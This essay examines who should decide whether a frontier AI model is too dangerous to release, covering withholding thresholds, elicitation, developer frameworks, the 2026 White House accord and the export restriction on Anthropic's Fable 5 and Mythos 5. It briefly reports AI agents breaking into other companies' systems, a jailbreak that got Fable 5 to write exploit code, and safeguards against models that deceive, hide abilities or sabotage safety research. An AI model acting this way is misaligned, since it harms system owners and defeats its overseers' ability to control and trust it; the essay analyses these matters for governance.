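# Who Decides Whether an AI Model Is Too Dangerous to Release: Disputed Thresholds in Agreements Among Developers

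## Withholding thresholds, release agreements and the ways a finding is disputed

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or speed up AI research itself. Many leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out how much dangerous capability is too much and what the company will do when a model reaches that level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in 2025. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

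A safety framework binds only the company that wrote it. If one developer withholds a dangerous model and a competitor releases an equally dangerous one, the public is no safer and the cautious developer has lost business. This problem has led to interest in release agreements, in which several developers accept common conditions for releasing or withholding models. Any such agreement needs someone to decide whether a model has met the conditions. The developer, a government institute (such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and an independent evaluator such as METR can each test the model, and they may well disagree.

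### From a threat to a determination

Suppose a developer fears that its model could help an amateur make a known pathogen. Its staff first write a threat model, which covers who the attacker is, which steps they have to complete, and where amateurs usually fail. A textbook can supply a laboratory protocol, but a model might also be able to look at a photograph of a failed culture and suggest what went wrong, so the staff would pay particular attention to troubleshooting.

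The developer uses its threat model to write a withholding threshold, a level of dangerous capability at or above which it will not release a model, or will release it only with specified safeguards. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, has two such levels, "High" and, above it, "Critical". A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, meaning help beyond what they could have found without the model. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

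Nobody can directly test whether a model would help amateurs make a biological weapon, since no responsible company will ask amateurs to grow a pathogen. Instead, developers put troubleshooting questions to the model, have experts grade its written plans, or run an uplift trial, in which one group of novices attempts a harmless but similar task with the model's help while a control group has only the internet. Ideally, they also decide in advance what score would alarm them. Each of these substitutes makes the conclusion less certain. A good score on written questions is evidence that the model could guide someone in a laboratory, which is in turn only evidence that it could help make a weapon.

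The score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Testers often use a version of the model without its trained refusals, because a refusal hides an ability without removing it. The number of attempts can also change the result. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is about 40% for ten attempts and about 92% for fifty. With an alarm score of 50%, the model would be cleared after ten attempts but not after fifty. Fifty is more realistic if a real attacker can retry easily and see at once whether an attack has worked. A result that clears a model may therefore reflect under-elicitation, which is testing that draws out less than the model can do.

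Finally, someone has to weigh the test results and make a determination, the formal finding that the model has or has not crossed the threshold. A miss, which clears a model that is over the threshold, largely harms the public, while a false alarm, which holds back a model that is under it, harms the developer first. It therefore matters a great deal whether the burden of proof is to show that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not.

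Developers have sometimes chosen the stricter rule. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold, although it had not established that it had. OpenAI made a similar announcement in August 2026. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) recounts that the company could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, and that the Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached such thresholds. Bilge writes for ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligent AI, and the paper's title reflects the group's view. If the newspaper's report is right, OpenAI broke up the team responsible for these assessments when they had just become difficult to make.

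### What people dispute in a finding

Two competent teams can disagree in good faith about a determination. Such disagreements may be about quite different things, and the kind of person who could settle one depends on what it is about.

Disputes over a finding are often about what the tests measured. *When AI builds itself*, an essay published by Anthropic's Anthropic Institute in June 2026, gives an example that concerns research skill, not weapons. The company collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour in a real working session. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the human's next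 move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic reported both figures and warned that the 64% was not a like-for-like comparison. If an agreement set its threshold at "better research judgement than a human expert", the party that wanted to release the model would cite the 20%, and the party that wanted to withhold it would cite the 64%.

Tests also have an upper limit on the capability they can measure. METR found that Mythos Preview could work on tasks for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Such a result establishes only a minimum, so it is of little use for deciding whether a model has crossed a much higher threshold.

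Other disputes concern what the threshold's words mean, and more testing will not settle them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, drew attention to the phrase "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in Anthropic's safety framework. It is unclear how much acceleration counts as dramatic, or what kind of progress is meant. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thought both figures overstated the true gain. Neither measures progress in AI directly, and a reader could accept every number and still not know whether the definition applied. Someone would have to interpret the definition, much as a judge interprets a law.

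The same threshold also raised the question of whether an expected crossing counts. In early November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and warned that it "may imminently meet" the definition, as Mowshowitz noted. The warning appeared in its S-1, the disclosure document that US law requires for such a sale. In an amended S-1 of 10 November, the company said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic's framework counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one. Under a framework that counted only observed effects, the same evidence would not have counted as a crossing.

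A developer that waits to observe a danger may discover it in a model that its own staff already use every day. Counting forecasts could prompt the developer to act earlier, but it may then hold back a product because of a prediction that no test can yet refute. In an agreement among rivals, counting forecasts also binds a company that forecasts candidly sooner than one that prefers not to forecast.

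People can also agree that a model has crossed the threshold but disagree about whether safeguards make its release acceptable. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, as the research group Epoch AI described in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). In the first weeks of the programme, called Project Glasswing, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, by Anthropic's count. A defender of the decision can point to flaws that attackers will now never exploit. A critic can reply that, by Anthropic's own account, people were struggling to patch the flaws as fast as the model found them, so any leak of the list or the model would be more serious. The argument changes again if a developer publishes a model's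 parameters, known as an open-weight release, because users can then train away its refusals on their own machines and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Finally, a developer may concede that its model has the capability but deny that the risk is new, given what is already available. OpenAI chose the tools that existed in 2021, before capable chatbots, as the baseline for its High biological threshold. A developer that used today's tools as the baseline would find less added risk in the same model. Mowshowitz also reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had managed to compromise the Firefox browser, and any company whose new model could do the same might fairly ask what withholding it would achieve. With a moving baseline, each release can look harmless compared with the one before while the total danger keeps growing. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it will eventually lead a developer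 to withhold a model when doing so protects nobody. Which is worse depends partly on whether an agreement would have made other developers stop too.

### The agreements that exist

In July 2023 seven US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to a release agreement. The signatories, who included China's Zhipu as well as the main American developers, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company would set its own thresholds and judge its own models. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose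 AI also define their own risk tiers, though a regulator oversees that code. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed a stricter scheme, coordinated pausing, in which if one developer's model failed dangerous-capability tests, other developers would pause too.

The most recent agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump signed the accord with representatives of six American companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press).

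Each of them made four voluntary commitments:

- to put "robust internal controls" on its AI systems;
- to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models;
- to engage an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work;
- to set up a committee of its board of directors, which reviews the reports of the internal and external auditors.

The companies also said they would work to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

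None of these commitments, as the press reported them, sets a withholding threshold, meaning a level of capability at which a signatory must hold a model back. Nor do they give anyone the job of settling a dispute over whether a model is too dangerous. The auditor comes closest, but checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, which doesn't establish that the model is safe to release. An auditor could give a clean report on a model that any other developer's framework would stop.

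The signatories had no deadlines until December. A White House task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, had formally adopted its charter by mid-October, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December, after the task force met with the companies, the White House published a timetable, described by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

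The companies will write the standards that their auditors will presumably apply, but they are to hire those auditors up to a month before the standards are due. As Stan pointed out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had already objected in October that the accord let the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*).

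Trump would not have taken this as a criticism. Rugaber and colleagues reported that he praised the companies for "self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms similarly for Axios: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". There is a case for starting with self-policing. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. The signatories left open turning the steps into law later, and a functioning audit would at least give a future adjudicator some records to work from. Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but neither he nor the White House's December timetable gave any such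 group a say over individual releases.

For now, a company can decide on its own to withhold a model. On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. No agreement required this or would have stopped a rival from releasing a similar model the next day.

### Who adjudicates

Three months before the accord, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of pausing frontier model development, a bigger step than withholding one finished model. They also expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

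They said a pause would require several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Verification regimes such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Cold War agreement that banned a class of missiles, took decades to build, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead. They added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who ...".

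They did not specify any of the three. A commentary from the National University of Singapore made this complaint, saying that Anthropic had described the pause button but left out the exit criteria, including what alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, would have to achieve before development could resume, and who would verify that it had. The complaint is fair, although the essay did not claim to offer a finished plan and promised further research and talks with policymakers and other developers.

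Compliance with a release agreement is easier to check than compliance with a limit on training, because outsiders can see a public release but may never learn of a secret training run. A release agreement still needs an adjudicator, because disputes over tests, wording, forecasts, safeguards and baselines can all arise over a single model that its developer wants to sell soon.

There are four main answers to who should decide. Each developer could decide for its own models, under its own safety framework. A government could decide, through an institute or department with the power to stop a release. Outside evaluators could decide, either separately or through a joint evaluation body, which would be a single assessor or panel that all the parties accept for all their models. Or the parties could agree in advance on a fixed trigger, based on a measurable quantity such as training compute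 or a test score, that settles the matter without further judgement.

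## The view that each developer should decide for its own models

Each developer already decides whether its own models are too dangerous to release, so people who hold this view are defending current practice. They argue that the developer knows the model best, can test it without exposing company secrets or the model's weights (its trained parameters), can act faster than any outside body, and is responsible for the result.

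### The case for self-assessment

The people who trained a model know what data went into it, which abilities improved along the way and which tests have become too easy for it. For some thresholds, such as Anthropic's for automated AI research, nearly all the evidence is inside the company. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company still listed as current on 2 December, quantifies "dramatic" acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling staff output is not enough to meet this test, because twice as much research work need not produce twice as much progress. An outsider would need the company's records of training runs, computing budgets and hiring to check such a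 finding.

Developers also have good reason to limit access, because each outside tester that holds a version of the model without its refusals is another place from which someone could steal it. Anthropic has become more careful even with its own employees. It used to promise the fully unredacted version of its risk findings to everyone with regular clearance, but since July it has promised that version to at least 200 employees.

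A recent example supports the argument about speed. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic did not have to persuade a regulator or wait for a rival to agree. Investors did not seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

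Amodei himself makes the argument about responsibility in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He also thinks good practice spreads. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, developers who are free to set their own standards will sometimes compete to be more careful.

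But Amodei does not think this is enough. In the same essay, he proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators (outsiders with employee-like access to a developer). He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try this on its own for only 14 days, so even a company that believes in waiting is apparently unwilling to wait 60 days while its competitors carry on. Only Anthropic can extend the six-week delay if it turns out to be too short.

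### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

At Anthropic, in-house specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether to go ahead with development or deployment. After deciding, they send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

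New models often come out between Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long account of test results, with each major release, and it adds a new risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz (2026) described how this worked for a model released in February, under an earlier version of the policy. One team tested the model for specific capabilities, a second team criticised that work, and the Responsible Scaling Officer received the results. Mowshowitz wrote that the chief executive then "decides whatever he wants".

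Anthropic has put some checks on this process. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and about once a year a third party reviews whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk that its models are misaligned. Claude may well find mistakes, but it is an odd choice of reviewer because it is itself an Anthropic model.

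Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may well arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it is working towards having reviewers finish before the board's review.

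It is unclear whether the second of these situations now applies. Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated the day before Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold. In the card, Anthropic said that this model had *not* met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner noted that both statements can be true, since the card covers one model and the filing covers where the company expects its research to go. But compulsory review depends on whether a *model* has crossed the threshold. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides questions of interpretation, such as whether a threshold that the company has met counts as one that its models have crossed.

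OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) called the "foundation" of its approach to severe risks when it published a separate document on legal compliance in May. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, but management makes the final decision, the news site The Decoder reported when the framework came out. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI also publishes system cards. If the Financial Times was right that OpenAI has dismantled its Preparedness team, the advisory group now depends on someone else for its evidence.

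Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google DeepMind tests its models for "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels so that assessment begins before a model reaches a critical one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the changes. Before a broad release, staff must write a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies. Google DeepMind says it will involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

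At all three companies, employees or executives test the model, recommend whether to release it, and make the decision. Outsiders can comment, and at Anthropic their comments are sometimes required, but none of them can stop a release.

### Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the research threshold then in force, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for this that they could no longer show it was below the threshold. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

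The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks). Anthropic reported in the model's *System Card* (2026) that none of the 16 respondents thought it could. The company determined that the model had not crossed the threshold.

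Anthropic did acknowledge how weak this was. In a note of 10 February, it said that ruling out that the threshold had been crossed now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". On the same day it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised with the previous model. Anthropic would have had to produce a similar analysis if the threshold had been crossed, so it did some of the extra work without conceding that it was required.

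METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It recommended a larger sample, differently framed questions and more finely graded answers.

Suppose 15 employees, chosen at random, all answer "no". If a share *p* of the whole staff would have said "yes", the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^15, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 18%. So the survey could have missed a dissenting minority of one employee in six.

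A larger sample would still have left other problems. The respondents worked for the company that wanted to sell the model, and they had to guess what engineers might achieve in three months. Staff at Anthropic disagreed even about how much the model had already raised their productivity. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, according to system card figures that Thompson (2026) quoted in *The Memo*.

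Anthropic's answer was still probably right. METR said that it would likely have rejected the conclusion on the original evidence alone, but that evidence from after the model's release suggested Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields. The company's staff may have known something that its tests could not show, as defenders of self-assessment would expect. But in February, when the decision mattered, nobody outside the company could have distinguished such knowledge from a lucky guess.

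### OpenAI's dispute with The Midas Project

The second case was about what a company's rules meant. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was using the stricter classification as a precaution.

Some of the safeguards that come with a High rating in cybersecurity are meant to catch a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before it deployed the model. The group said that OpenAI had therefore broken a new California law, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and prohibits misleading statements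 about whether they have.

OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex.

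OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can break into computers but loses track of its plan after an hour is less likely to do serious damage on its own initiative. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published its clarification with the first model to which the rule applied. Its reading also meant that OpenAI had to judge both the model's autonomy and its hacking ability, instead of hacking ability alone. In July, Fortune reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

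More testing would not have settled this dispute over wording, though it could have improved Anthropic's survey. When a company writes a rule, applies it and explains afterwards what the rule meant, a critic can only complain or hope that a public authority looks into it.

Companies can also change the rule. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated-research threshold in April and again in July 2026. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic said it wanted to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The explanation is plausible, and the board must approve such changes. But a developer that decides for itself can lower its chance of crossing a threshold by changing the definition, without testing anything.

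### What changes in an agreement

A company's own policy mainly has to satisfy the company, its customers and the law. In a release agreement, each party gives up something valuable on the understanding that the others will do the same. If every developer still judges its own models, as under the Seoul commitments, each party has to rely on the others' findings, which it cannot check.

Suppose that one new model in five is over the withholding threshold. A careful developer misses one in ten of these, a careless developer misses six in ten, and neither raises false alarms. When the careful developer clears a model, the chance that it is over the threshold is (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2%. For the careless developer, it is about 13%. Rivals see the same announcement in both cases, so if they think the two kinds of developer are equally likely, they will put the chance at about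 8%. The careful developer has paid for better tests, and perhaps accepted some delays, without gaining any more trust from its rivals, who also trust the careless developer more than its tests justify.

Publishing more would help convince competitors that a developer's findings are sound, but the information that would convince them is often what they would most like to have, such as details of training methods that could help them catch up. Even METR, which does not build competing models, reviews Anthropic's reports under an arrangement that lets Anthropic redact non-public information from what METR publishes.

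The parties may also mean different things when they clear a model. OpenAI measures added biological risk against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic, in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A rival that had held back its own product under the same clause would object to the reply that OpenAI gave The Midas Project. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, but an agreement that lets each developer interpret its own framework gives the drafter the benefit of the ambiguity.

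Self-assessment is more convincing when a developer reports that its own model has crossed a danger threshold. A company has little reason to make up a finding that will lose it sales, so an agreement could accept these reports without much checking and look more closely when a developer says its model is below the threshold. This argument has limits, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises the model, and Anthropic's share price rose on the news of its delay. Accepting such reports also wouldn't catch a developer that reports a crossing late or not at all. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, almost four months before Anthropic announced a crossing.

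In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and if its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. But it admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether these conditions are met. Anthropic also says in the policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. It suggests national regulation, harmonised between countries, with auditors or standards bodies doing some of this work voluntarily in the meantime.

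## The view that a government should decide

A government can order every developer in its territory to hold back a dangerous model, including those that have not signed an agreement. No company can do that to a rival, and this is the main attraction of letting a government decide.

### The case for a public decision

The developer most likely to release a dangerous model is also most likely to stay out of a voluntary agreement, but it cannot opt out of a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would allow government-approved private assessors to test models, but thinks no arrangement of private assessors can replace the government's authority to act.

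Another argument for letting a government decide is democratic. Setting a threshold for withholding a model means deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product. Testers can estimate the danger, but their technical skill gives them no special right to decide that it is worth accepting. Voters can remove a government that decides badly, whereas most of the people whom releasing a dangerous model would harm have no say at Anthropic or OpenAI.

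Governments also know things that developers don't. A developer can measure how well its model attacks a certain kind of industrial control software, but an intelligence agency may know that a hostile group has already broken into power companies that use that software. That would make the test result much more alarming.

Finally, officials do not lose revenue when they withhold a model, though a government has interests of its own. On 5 June 2026, President Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to the agencies' own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government that is also a customer may want a model released quickly, or may be content to use it before the public can.

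Dario Amodei, whose company would be among the first affected, called for such a power the same month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI models to aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before they can carry passengers. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain level of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The tester could be a public agency, like the US Federal Aviation Administration, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

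Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws. He argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that it was time for binding rules. He wanted to limit the blocking power to the four risks and to protect developers against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The essay does not specify how much risk is unacceptable or which official would decide.

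Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A compute threshold would exempt small developers from compulsory testing, which weakens the accusation, but a company of Anthropic's size could still afford the testing more easily than a new competitor that had just crossed the threshold.

### Which public bodies can stop a release

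The two best-known government institutes can tell a developer that its model looks dangerous, but they cannot block its release. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and other leading developers joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, also relies on developers to give it access.

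The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers on paper. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need its approval before a launch, and they can contest the classification of their model as posing systemic risk.

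California's SB 53, the law that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking, also requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents. The state can seek fines from a company that breaks these rules, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model if the release complies with a weak framework.

No public body in the United States had an explicit legal power to block a model because it was too capable, but the federal government restricted three models in the summer of 2026.

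### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on advanced AI and cybersecurity. He gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

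The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before an early, limited release, and the public may have to wait longer.

Trump made no finding about any particular model. Even a "covered" designation only identifies a model the government would like to see early, and does not mean the model is too dangerous to release. The designation also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered.

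Developers cannot check the designation against published criteria because the benchmark is classified. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The order gives developers no rights enforceable in court, although a developer that disagrees can decline to take part. Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licensing system, and a legal commentary in Just Security argued that he would have needed statutory authority to create one.

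### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

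Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, nevertheless found a jailbreak, a way to get around the safeguards. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed an export licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

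Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, the Miami Herald reported.

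The government's exact findings are unclear. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China. It did not explain which of these uses the models made possible, and it restricted foreign nationals of every country, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported. He added that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

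Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, compared the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. The public could not tell who was right because the government had published no threshold or technical finding, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complained.

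Anthropic later published some evidence for its side, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything new. It is weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have obtained by developing the researchers' technique, which may have been the government's real worry.

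Anthropic had no hearing before the letter took effect. It complied and negotiated. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June. The Harvard Law Review essay found merit in the argument that using a model over the internet is not an export, because the user never receives the model's weights. Rozenshtein thought the government's legal theory was at least plausible on its face. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

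### The return of the two models

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again after determining that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his reason, an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export law, diversion means that a product reaches people who should not have it. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

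By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests.

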